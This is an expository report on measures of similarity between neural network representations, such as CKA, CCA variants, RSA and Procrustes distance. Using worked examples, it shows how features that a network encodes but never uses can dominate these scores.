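# Similarity measures for neural network representations and the features they ignore

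## What is compared when two networks' representations are compared?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for every input. Researchers call a layer's activations the network's representation of the input at that layer, and they have developed many measures of how similar two networks' representations are. The best known include linear regression, canonical correlation analysis, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes shape distance. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines 53 measures, including those that compare networks' outputs.

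The representational scores are all computed from the activations of two networks on the same inputs. The calculation leaves out what each network then does with those activations. This matters because a layer can hold a lot of information that the rest of the network never needs.

### The table of activations

Suppose a researcher shows 1,000 photographs to an image classifier and records the responses of a layer of 512 units. The responses form a representation matrix with 1,000 rows and 512 columns. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one photograph, and each column holds one unit's response to all of them. Klabunde and colleagues call this matrix R, with N rows for the inputs and D columns for the units. A second network, given the same photographs, yields a second matrix R′. Its rows correspond to the same photographs in the same order, but it may have a different number of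 columns. A representational similarity measure takes the two matrices and returns a number.

The rows correspond but the columns do not, which causes most of the difficulty. Unit 17 in one network has no special relation to unit 17 in another, because training starts from random weights and the unit that learns to respond to a given feature is determined by chance. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that shuffling the units within a trained layer, and rearranging the connecting weights to match, does not change what the network computes. The number of possible orderings of a 512-unit layer has more than 1,100 digits.

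Searching for the best pairing of units solves only part of the problem, because two networks may spread the same content over different numbers of units. Li and colleagues imagine one network that covers the variety of human faces with six units and another that does so with five. Once five pairs are made, the sixth unit is left with an almost unrelated partner. If one layer is wider than the other, some units must go without a partner. The scale of a unit's activations is also arbitrary. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists scaling among the symmetries that let networks with different weights compute the same thing. With the common activation function that passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Most measures therefore compare the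 structure of the matrix as a whole and do not require individual units to match.

### What the comparisons are for

One reason to compare representations is to understand training itself. Li and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points, and all four reached nearly the same accuracy. They wanted to know whether the copies had learned largely the same features or "radically different sets of features that happen to perform similarly". The answer also has practical uses. For instance, if researchers knew which units correspond, they might be able to average the weights of separately trained copies, which otherwise does not work well.

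Neuroscientists have a different reason, which is to learn whether brains and artificial networks follow similar principles. Both distribute computation over many simple units but differ in nearly everything else, so the question remains open. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams compares this work to kidney physiology. In the 1960s, biologists found that species with a thicker renal medulla, the kidney's inner region, produce more concentrated urine. Thickness was worth measuring because it pointed towards the mechanism that concentrates urine. Williams argues that similarity scores likewise matter insofar as they lead to computational mechanisms.

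Engineers also use the scores to check what fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task, has changed. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes CKA as a standard tool for this kind of question in language models. In a typical application, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares each layer before and after fine-tuning and treats a score of 1 as "unchanged". Another part of the paper's analysis uses differences in the model's output scores. CKA is a useful complement because it "does not pass through the output head", the final stage that converts activations into predictions, but for the same reason a low score could reflect a change that has no effect on the model's outputs.

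### Encoded, decodable, used

A feature is a property of the input that can be recovered from a layer's activations, such as an animal's species or its position in the frame. People often say that a layer "represents" a feature, which can mean any of three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the layer encodes the property at all. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines this using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A layer encodes a property if the mutual information between the two exceeds some threshold above zero. The definition doesn't require the information to be easy to extract.

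Decodability adds that requirement. A readout is a map that turns a layer's activations into an output, and a linear readout takes weighted sums of the units. A property is decodable if some readout, from a family the researcher has specified, recovers it to within a stated error. What counts as decodable depends heavily on the family. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of the eye in their review *Use and usability*. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but a linear readout cannot extract it. The visual system needs several more stages of processing to make it explicit.

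Whether a feature is used depends on the particular network's downstream computation, which is everything the network does to a layer's activations on the way to its output. The feature is used if changing it inside the layer changes that output on the inputs considered. Successful decoding cannot establish this, because the researcher supplied the decoder. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* states as a proposition that a readout can recover a property from a classifier's representation even when forcing the property to take one value or another makes no difference to the classifier's output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) urge researchers who study the inner workings of networks to separate decodability from use in the same way, and they draw on a long argument in neuroscience about what decoding proves. They recommend removing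 or altering the information and checking whether the downstream computation changes as expected.

A network can also use a property that no linear readout detects, because its later layers are usually nonlinear, much as the brain does with signals from the retina. A researcher who tests only linear readouts can therefore count some properties of a layer that the network doesn't use and miss others that it does.

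### A cat, a dog and the position of both

Take a classifier that sorts photographs of pets into cats and dogs. Where the animal sits in the frame has no bearing on the right answer. Shrink the last hidden layer to two units, with activations a and b. Write s for the species (+1 for a cat, −1 for a dog) and p for the position (from −1 at the far left to +1 at the far right), and suppose that training has produced

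a = s + p and b = s − p.

The network's readout adds the two units. Since a + b = 2s, position cancels out, and the output is positive for cats and negative for dogs. Subtracting the units instead gives a − b = 2p, which recovers the animal's position exactly, so position is decodable even though the network does not use it.

Both units affect the output, though. Deleting b changes the output from 2s to s + p, which varies with the animal's position. Most labels stay correct, but the margin shrinks as a cat nears the left edge of the frame or a dog nears the right, and at those edges both score zero. Deleting a has the same effect with left and right exchanged. An unused feature can be encoded in units that the network uses, so a researcher cannot rely on removing it by discarding units that seem not to matter.

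Real classifiers carry such content. Baker and colleagues cite a network trained only to categorise objects, in which a linear readout could recover an object's pose, the way it is turned, from the intermediate layers. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* reports that a classifier could decode an object's location from every layer examined in CORnet-S, a categorisation network, as long as the background had little or no clutter. These results show only that pose and location can be decoded. In an early layer, either may well help later layers work out the category, and showing otherwise would require an intervention.

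The two-unit example also shows where an unused feature can lie. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. That direction in activation space is the null space of the readout, meaning the directions along which a change doesn't affect the output. *Keep Moving* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2023), a study of how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones, works out the null space for the last hidden layer of a classifier. The readout there has one vector of weights for each class. Changes along the directions those vectors span affect the output, and everything at right angles to them is null space. With 512 units and ten classes, the vectors span at most ten dimensions, so the null space has at least 502.

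Even within the visible part, some changes may not matter. For instance, adding the same amount to all ten class scores changes none of the probabilities that a classifier normally computes from them. In earlier layers, a direction can matter for one photograph but not another, because the downstream computation is nonlinear. Anthes and colleagues estimate the relevant directions in those layers from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.

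### Two kinds of similarity

Klabunde and colleagues divide measures into two groups. Representational measures compare the matrices of activations that the same inputs produce in a chosen pair of layers, one from each network. Functional measures compare what the networks do, and the simplest ones compare two classifiers' accuracies or count how often they pick different labels. The survey also includes stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a small connecting layer into the later layers of another and tests how well the hybrid performs. Outputs are much easier to compare than activations because the output column for "cat" means the same thing in both networks.

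Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks that behave alike may have quite different representations, so they conclude that representational and functional similarity scores should not, in general, be expected to correlate. They also caution that two classifiers may agree on a set of easy images but disagree on unusual ones.

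*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines functional and representational similarity differently. It calls two representations functionally similar with respect to a task if neither contains any information about the right answer that the other lacks. Ideal readouts would then do equally well on both, whatever the networks' actual readouts do. It calls two representations representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input, and it proves from these definitions that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The survey offers no such guarantee, but the two are consistent because the proof concerns what could be extracted from a layer, while the survey concerns the network's output. The proof is sound given its definitions, but it doesn't address whether the networks use the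 information. The rest of this report uses "functional similarity" in the survey's sense.

The difference between "could" and "does" also matters for invariance. A measure is invariant to a change in the activations if the change doesn't affect its score. Some invariance is necessary because the order of units is arbitrary, and a measure that penalised reordering would score networks as different even when they were the same in every way that matters. Many measures also ignore any rotation of the activations, and some ignore every invertible linear transformation. One argument for this broader invariance, which Klabunde and colleagues trace to earlier work on canonical correlation, is that a linear layer coming next could undo the transformation without changing the network's behaviour.

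A new readout could recover the same information from a rotated representation, but the network's actual next layer may not. If we rotate the activations of the two pet-sorting units by a quarter turn, the pair (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The distances and angles between photographs stay the same, so a measure that ignores rotation gives the old and new matrices a perfect score. A readout adjusted to the rotation would still separate cats from dogs. The original readout, however, adds the two units as before, and their sum is now a − b, or 2p, so its output depends only on where the animal sits.

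A score computed from activations alone cannot distinguish the species network from the position network. Baker and colleagues similarly criticize representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method closely related to CKA, for comparing internal states across networks without considering their downstream effects. Such a score might still be a good guide to function in practice if trained networks devote most of their activity to the features they use. How good a guide it is also depends on the choice of score, because different scores give different weight to the same parts of the matrix.

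## How do the standard measures turn activations into a score?

All the standard measures start from the two networks' representation matrices, X and Y, computed from N inputs. The researcher first subtracts each column's average so that a unit's baseline activity doesn't affect the score. The measures differ in how freely one matrix can be transformed to fit the other, and in how much weight a match along a strong direction of activity gets relative to a weak one.

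The pet-sorting layer has units a = s + p and b = s − p, where s is the species and p is the position. Suppose half the photographs show cats and both species appear evenly across the frame. Then s has a variance of 1 and p has a variance of 1/3. Suppose also that a second network has a single unit, c = s, which carries only the species.

### Linear regression

The simplest approach is to predict each unit in X from a weighted sum of the units in Y. If B is the table of weights, the score is

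R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²,

where the minimum runs over all choices of B and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a table. R² is the fraction of X's variance that Y can predict, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.

The R² score depends on which network is used to predict the other. The two-unit layer predicts c perfectly, since c = (a + b)/2, so R² is 1. In the other direction, c predicts the species part of a and b but none of the position part, so R² is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. This asymmetry can be informative because it shows that one layer contains everything in the other and more, but it is awkward for anyone who wants a single distance between two networks.

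The two layers also differ in which transformations leave R² unchanged. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, any invertible linear transformation of the predicting layer preserves R², because the fitted weights can undo it. The predicted layer can only be rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled without changing the score.

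Regression also needs held-out data, because a weighted sum of enough units can fit anything, including noise. If Y has p units unrelated to X, least squares will still explain about p/(N − 1) of X's variance on the inputs used for the fit. With 512 units and 1,000 photographs, that is an R² of about 0.51 between unrelated layers. Researchers therefore fit the weights on some inputs and compute R² on others. Unrelated layers then score around zero or below, since a bad prediction can be worse than guessing the average.

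### Canonical correlation and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two layers symmetrically. It finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same layer, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The correlations of these pairs, called canonical correlations, each lie between 0 and 1. The score is usually their mean, though some researchers average the squares instead.

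In practice, researchers usually find all the pairs at once, using a method that Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) describe in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. The first step is to whiten each layer, which means transforming it so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions correlate. The second is a singular value decomposition of the table of covariances between the two whitened layers. This decomposition splits any table into perpendicular patterns, each with a size called its singular value. Here, the singular values are the canonical correlations.

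Whitening makes CCA invariant to every invertible linear transformation, because it undoes any stretching of a direction. It also gives a barely active direction as much weight as the most active one. The pet example has only one canonical correlation, because the second layer has only one unit. That correlation is 1, so the score is perfect even though only one of the layers holds the position.

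CCA gives full weight to directions with very little variance, even though small disturbances can change them completely. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced *SVCCA*, or singular vector CCA, which discards the weakest directions before running CCA. It keeps enough of the strongest to account for a fixed fraction of each layer's variance, typically 99 per cent. Raghu and colleagues present the method as invariant to affine transformations, which are linear transformations plus a shift. Kornblith and colleagues point out that this holds only if the transformation doesn't change which directions SVCCA keeps, and stretching a weak direction far enough will make SVCCA keep it.

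Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed, keeps all the directions but takes a weighted mean of the canonical correlations instead of a plain one. The weight of each canonical direction h in the first layer is the sum of the absolute inner products between h and the activations of each unit in that layer, so directions that account for more of the layer's activity get more weight. Because the weights come from only one layer, swapping the layers can change the score. Rotating the first layer can also change it, because a sum of absolute values depends on the axes. If PWCCA used squared inner products in the weights and squared correlations in the average, the score would equal the regression R².

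The reasoning behind PWCCA bears on whether similarity scores reflect a network's function. Morcos and colleagues compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end of training. Many canonical correlations were still changing well after performance had levelled off. The directions that settled early stayed stable, while the others kept drifting. They concluded that the drifting directions were probably noise that the network did not need. That is plausible, but they inferred it from timing and did not test it by removing those directions. The weights they chose depend on how active a direction is, not on when it settled or whether the network needs it. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) says the weighting plays down "noisy, low-variance components", but a low-variance direction need not be noise.

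### Comparing pairs of inputs

Neuroscientists often use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares networks without matching their units. For each network, they calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, then correlate the two lists of distances. A thousand photographs give 499,500 pairs. The classic version uses a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances, while others use the Pearson correlation. Either way, the score runs from −1 to 1.

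In the two-unit pet layer, two cats at opposite edges of the frame are 2.83 apart, and so are a cat and a dog in the same place. In the one-unit layer, the two cats are 0 apart and the cat and dog are 2 apart. Mismatches like this lower the RSA score, which can be computed without matching units between the layers.

Papers disagree on whether RSA is invariant to rotation. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* lists it as invariant. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe it as sensitive to rotation. Both can be right, because RSA can use different definitions of distance. Rotation preserves Euclidean distances. But many researchers define distance as one minus the correlation between two inputs' activations across units,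 and rotation can change this distance a great deal. The two cats at opposite edges have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), which correlate at −1. After a quarter turn they become (0, 2) and (−2, 0), which correlate at +1.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares pairs of inputs, but by inner product. Each layer gets a Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. CKA multiplies matching entries of the two Gram matrices, adds up the products and divides by the overall sizes of both matrices, so the score lies between 0 and 1. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) defined the measure for a different purpose, choosing among kernels, which are functions that measure how alike two inputs are. Kornblith and colleagues brought it to the comparison of networks. They also showed that the same number comes from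 comparing units:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Here XᵀY holds the inner product of every unit in X with every unit in Y, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling a representation doesn't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. In the pet example, the species direction of the two-unit layer has variance 2 and the position direction has variance 2/3, so CKA is 2/√(2² + (2/3)²), or 0.95.

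Kornblith and colleagues rejected the broader invariance of CCA. They argued that some linear transformations would alter training even if the next layer could undo them. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the activations changes the course of learning, while rotating them does not. They also found that networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions. This is good evidence that variance reflects something systematic about training, but it doesn't establish whether later layers rely on each direction in proportion to its variance.

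Linear CKA and the CCA family detect only correspondences that a linear transformation can express. Umar and Laio (*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, 2026) therefore avoided CKA and SVCCA and instead tested whether an input's nearest neighbours in one network predict its neighbours in the other. Kornblith and colleagues tried a nonlinear version of CKA and found that it gave similar results to linear CKA in most of their experiments.

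### Procrustes distance

Orthogonal Procrustes distance asks how closely one set of activations can be laid over the other by rotation and reflection alone:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖,

where the minimum runs over all orthogonal transformations Q. If one layer is narrower, the researcher can pad it with columns of zeros. A single singular value decomposition, of XᵀY, gives the best Q. The squared distance is then ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values.

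This is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match and there is no fixed maximum. Doubling all the activations in one layer changes it. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) contrasts it with an angular version that ignores overall scale:

cos θ = ‖XᵀY‖\* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖).

The angle θ ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. For the two pet layers, the best rotation turns the c axis by 45 degrees, onto the line along which a and b increase together. No rotation can match the position, which leaves θ at exactly 30 degrees.

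Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2024) proved in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the two layers' Gram matrices. It therefore depends on exactly the same information as CKA, even though it fits an alignment between units and CKA does not. The two measures can still disagree considerably. If θ is the angular form of Procrustes distance, and r and r′ are the numbers of independent directions in the two layers, then cos² θ lies between CKA/√(rr′) and CKA multiplied by the smaller of r and r′. For two layers with 500 directions each, these bounds allow cos² θ to be up to 500 times larger or smaller than CKA. In simulations with random matrices, Harvey and colleagues found that CKA and cos θ could differ by a factor of two or three.

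### Generalized shape metrics

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) showed in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that many of these measures are versions of one construction. A researcher picks a preprocessing map φ, which puts every layer into a common space, and a set G of permitted alignments. The distance is whatever remains after the best alignment:

d(X, Y) = min ‖φ(X) − φ(Y)T‖, over all T in G.

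Procrustes distance centres the activations, then aligns them using any rotation or reflection. Allowing only reorderings of the units gives a much stricter comparison, which matches units one to one. For convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, Williams and colleagues let the researcher rotate the filters' outputs while keeping the positions fixed. A measure that flattens position and filter into one long list of units can treat an image and a scrambled copy of it as equivalent.

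The construction yields a true metric, a distance with the familiar properties of distances in space, if G is a group and every alignment in G preserves distances. G is a group if it includes the alignment that changes nothing, the inverse of every alignment in it, and the result of applying any two of its alignments in succession. Most existing scores don't satisfy the triangle inequality, the property of a metric that the distance from X to Y is never greater than the distance from X to a third point M plus the distance from M to Y.

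To see why the triangle inequality holds for d, suppose we apply the best alignment of Y to M, then the best alignment of M to X. Together, these align Y to X. The combination belongs to G because G is a group, but it may not be the best alignment of Y to X, so d(X, Y) is at most the distance that remains after applying it. By the ordinary triangle inequality, that distance is at most the distance from X to the aligned M plus the distance from the aligned M to the aligned Y. The first term is d(X, M). The second is d(M, Y), because the final alignment moves M and Y together and preserves the distance between them. This argument fails for regression at several points. The fitted map can flatten a layer, as happens when a and b predict c, and then it has no inverse and doesn't preserve distances.

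The triangle inequality matters most when sorting many networks into groups, because clustering methods rely on the fact that if two networks are both close to a third, they can't be far from each other. One minus a similarity score often violates this rule. Suppose three layers lie along an arc, 10 degrees apart. One minus the cosine is 0.015 for each neighbouring pair but 0.060 for the outer pair, twice the sum of the two smaller distances. Using the angle itself as the distance fixes the problem, and taking the arccosine of CKA turns it into a metric in the same way.

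Such violations occur in real data. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain and found that 17 of the 1,128 pairs violated the inequality under one minus the cosine, and 14 did under a standard version of RSA. About 10 per cent of 100,000 sampled pairs of artificial networks, compared at their first layer, also violated it. Switching to the proper metric changed how the brain regions clustered, but the two clustering trees were still about 85 per cent similar.

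The framework also connects Procrustes distance to CCA. If the preprocessing fully whitens each layer, the angle between the layers after the best rotation has a cosine equal to the mean canonical correlation. Partial whitening, controlled by a number α from 0 to 1, falls between the two measures. The main formula of Williams and colleagues changes each singular value σ to ασ + (1 − α). Setting α = 1 leaves the singular values unchanged and gives Procrustes distance, while α = 0 makes them all equal and gives CCA. Intermediate values make the calculation more stable when some directions have almost no variance.

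The supplement to the same work uses a different formula, in which σ becomes σ/√((1 − α)σ² + α). The two formulas agree at α = 0 and α = 1 but differ in between. For example, two layers might each have one direction with singular value 3 and another with singular value 1, and share only the stronger one. At α = 0.5, the main formula gives a cosine of 0.80 and the supplement's gives 0.64. A reported value of α is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

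### Scores that rise by chance

Two unrelated layers should score zero, but they often score higher when the number of inputs is limited. The problem is worst for CCA. With 1,000 photographs and two unrelated layers of 512 units, at least 25 of the canonical correlations must equal exactly 1, because two 512-dimensional subspaces of a 999-dimensional space must share at least 25 dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues proved a more general result. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any measure that is unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same score for every such layer with independent rows, because some invertible transformation turns any one of them into any other. Some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images, so these measures cannot distinguish such layers even when given the whole training set.

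CKA stays informative for longer, but it drifts upwards as layers widen because of the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each input's inner product with itself. These entries are positive and, in a random layer, grow in proportion to the number of units. The terms summed in each off-diagonal entry partly cancel, so those entries grow much more slowly. Two wide random layers therefore both have nearly diagonal Gram matrices, which raises their CKA score. For unrelated random layers with p units each and N inputs, an approximation of CKA that Murphy and colleagues cite reduces to p/(p + N + 1). With 1,000 photographs, that is 0.34 for layers of 512 units and 0.84 for layers of 5,120.

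This can be misleading in practice. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 of the same images. Shuffling the scans, so that each was paired with the wrong image, barely lowered the standard CKA score. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models, where adding random noise to a representation raised standard CKA.

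The usual remedy is debiased CKA. It sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero and adjusts the centring to match. If K and L are the resulting matrices and **1** is a column of ones, the numerator of CKA becomes

H(K, L) = [tr(KL) − 2·**1**ᵀKL**1**/(N − 2) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**)/((N − 1)(N − 2))] / (N(N − 3)),

where tr(KL) is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K)H(L, L)), and it can now be negative. In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, debiased CKA fell to about zero for shuffled scans. With the scans in the right order it stayed positive, though small, and recovered a pattern known from earlier work: early visual areas resemble a classifier's early layers, and later areas its later layers.

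Debiasing corrects for too few inputs but not for too few recorded units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the debiased score is too low when a recording captures only some of the neurons. The error depends on how many dimensions the full activity effectively occupies. If two perfectly aligned populations each occupy 300 dimensions and the researcher records 200 neurons from each, their formula predicts an average score of about 0.40 instead of 1. They offer an estimator that corrects for limited samples of both inputs and units. Missing units are mainly a problem in brain recordings, since anyone with access to an artificial network can record every unit in a layer.

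Other measures need their own corrections. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose one that works for any score. They shuffle the rows of one table many times, find the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed, and rescale so that this threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. This raises the chance score further because a deeper network offers more pairs to choose from. In that case, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search for each shuffle.

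The correction weakened some of the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even when one network handles images and the other text. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, and for Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that only compares each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks. Size therefore explains much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry, but not the similarity in neighbours.

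Shuffling and debiasing remove similarity that would arise between unrelated layers, but not similarity from features that both networks encode and neither uses. If two pet classifiers both encode the animal's position in each photograph, their activations correspond even if neither uses position to identify the species. Shuffling the photographs destroys this correspondence along with the one for species, so subtracting the shuffled baseline leaves both in the score.

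### How much each direction counts

Even with unlimited data, the measures would disagree, because they give different weight to the same directions. Singular values make this precise. Let the patterns in X be u₁, u₂ and so on, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and let the patterns in Y be v₁, v₂ and so on, with singular values τ₁, τ₂ and so on. A direction's variance is proportional to the square of its singular value. Write ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² for the overlap between two patterns, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are the same. Kornblith and colleagues showed that the mean squared canonical correlation is just the sum of all the overlaps, divided by the number of units in the narrower layer. CKA is a weighted version:

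CKA = Σᵢⱼ σᵢ² τⱼ² ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σσᵢ⁴ √Στⱼ⁴).

Each overlap counts in proportion to the product of the two variances. If two layers have the same singular values, a shared direction contributes the square of its variance. Procrustes has no equally simple formula in general, but when the patterns match one for one, each contributes σᵢτᵢ to the numerator of cos θ. This contribution equals the pattern's variance if the layers have the same singular values.

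In the earlier example, two layers each have singular values of 3 and 1. The strong direction's variance share, its fraction of the layer's variance, is 90 per cent, and the weak direction's is 10 per cent. If the layers share only the strong direction, CKA is 81/82, or 0.99, the Procrustes cosine is 0.90 and the mean canonical correlation is 0.50. If they share only the weak direction, CKA drops to 0.01 and the Procrustes cosine to 0.10, but the mean canonical correlation is still 0.50. The SVCCA score depends on the cut-off. At 99 per cent, SVCCA keeps both directions and gives the same 0.50 as the mean canonical correlation. At 90 per cent, it keeps only the strong direction, so it gives 1 if the layers share that direction and 0 if they share only the weak one.

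None of these weights depends on the readout, though a network can rely on a weak direction through large outgoing weights and ignore a strong one whose outgoing weights are zero. The table compares the measures, and its last column gives the scores for these two layers.

| Measure | Transformations that leave it unchanged | Symmetric? | Metric? | Weight given to directions | Score if only the strong / only the weak direction is shared |
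|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (R²) | Predicting layer: any invertible linear map. Predicted layer: rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | No | No | By variance in the predicted layer | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map of either layer | Yes | No, but its arccosine is for layers of equal width | All alike | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| SVCCA (99% cut-off) | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling; other linear maps only if the same directions survive the cut | Yes | No | All alike above the cut-off, none below | 0.50 / 0.50 |
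| PWCCA | Layer that sets the weights: reordering of units, uniform scaling. Other layer: any invertible linear map | No | No | By contribution to the activity of one layer | 0.75 / 0.25 |
| RSA | With Euclidean distances: rotation, reflection, uniform scaling. With correlation distances: not rotation | Yes | No | Mostly by variance, depending on the distance used | Depends on the inputs |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Yes | No, but its arccosine is | By variance squared | 0.99 / 0.01 |
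| Procrustes | Rotation, reflection; also uniform scaling in the angular version | Yes | Yes | By variance | 0.90 / 0.10 (cosine) |

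## How can features that neither network uses decide the score?

The similarity scores don't account for the readout, so an unused feature can make two networks that do unrelated things score far higher than two that behave identically.

### Two pairs of networks

In this example, a set of pet photographs varies in four ways. Each shows a cat or a dog (u), indoors or outdoors (v), in bright or dim light (s), with the animal facing left or right (t). The letter s stood for species in the earlier example but stands for brightness here. Each feature takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, and the four are independent, so all 16 combinations are equally common.

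Each network has a hidden layer of two units. Its readout copies the first unit and gives the second a weight of zero.

In pair A, the hidden layers are (u, 3s) and (v, 3s). The first network outputs the species and the second outputs the setting. Both layers encode brightness, but neither network uses it. Since species and setting are independent, the two outputs match on half the photographs, as two coin tosses would.

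In pair B, the hidden layers are (u, 3s) and (u, 3t). Both networks output the species, so they agree on every photograph. Their layers share the one feature that the networks use. They differ only in the unused feature, which is brightness in one network and the direction the animal faces in the other.

In every layer, the used feature has a variance of 1 and the unused feature has a variance of 9, so the unused feature accounts for 90 per cent of the variance.

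### The scores

Each layer has one strong and one weak direction, in the same proportion as the two layers scored in the earlier table. Pair A shares only the strong direction and pair B only the weak one, so the scores in that table apply here too. They follow from XᵀY/N, whose entries are average products of features. Products of independent features average to zero, so the only non-zero entry is 9 for pair A, from brightness with itself, and 1 for pair B, from species with itself. Within each layer, XᵀX/N has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its overall size is √(1² + 9²), or √82.

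CKA is therefore 9²/(√82 × √82) for pair A, which is 81/82, or 0.99. For pair B, whose networks behave identically, it is 1/82, or 0.01, close to the minimum of 0.

Regression predicts the shared unit perfectly and the other unit not at all. The shared unit accounts for 90% of the variance in pair A, so R² is 0.9 in either direction. In pair B it accounts for 10%, so R² is 0.1. The Procrustes cosine has the same values.

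In both pairs, one canonical correlation is 1 and the other is 0, so the mean is 0.5. PWCCA gives the strong direction a weight of 3 and the weak one a weight of 1, so the score is 3/4 for pair A and 1/4 for pair B.

For RSA, the distance between two photographs in the layer (u, 3s) is 0 if they match in both features, 2 if only the species differs, 6 if only the brightness differs and 6.3 if both differ. The order depends mostly on brightness, and species only breaks ties. In a large collection the four distances are equally common, and the rank correlation between the two networks' lists of distances is 0.8 for pair A and 0.2 for pair B.

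The factor of 3 was arbitrary. The last column of the table replaces it with any positive number k, and pair B's score is always 1 minus pair A's.

| Measure | Pair A: unrelated outputs | Pair B: identical outputs | Pair A if the unused unit has strength k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 | k⁴/(k⁴ + 1) |
| Regression R² | 0.90 | 0.10 | k²/(k² + 1) |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.90 | 0.10 | k²/(k² + 1) |
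| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 if k is above 1, 0.20 if below |
| PWCCA | 0.75 | 0.25 | k/(k + 1) |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The readout gives the second unit a weight of zero whatever k is, so changing k can move either pair's CKA to any value between 0 and 1 without changing any output. At k = 10, pair A scores 0.9999. At k = 1/3, the used feature is the stronger one and the order reverses, with pair A at 0.01 and pair B at 0.99. Variance-weighted scores therefore track functional similarity when the features a network uses are also its strongest. Morcos and colleagues based PWCCA on a similar hypothesis, which is false for these two pairs, that directions accounting for more of a layer's activity are likely to matter more to it.

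### Why equal weighting does not help

Mean canonical correlation gives both pairs the same score, which is at least better than scoring pair A higher. Kornblith and colleagues objected that it disregards the strength of components and wanted a measure that gives large components more weight, but in this example that weighting would make the comparison worse.

With equal weighting, the score no longer depends on how strong the unused features are, but it does depend on how many there are. If each network has nine unused features instead of one, the mean canonical correlation rises to 0.9 for pair A, where the networks share all nine, and falls to 0.1 for pair B, where they share none.

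Unused features can decide the score in real layers because a ten-class readout uses at most ten of a 512-unit layer's directions. If activity fills all 512 dimensions, two networks that share everything except what their readouts use could have a mean canonical correlation of 502/512, or 0.98. Two networks with identical class scores and nothing else in common could get 10/512, or 0.02.

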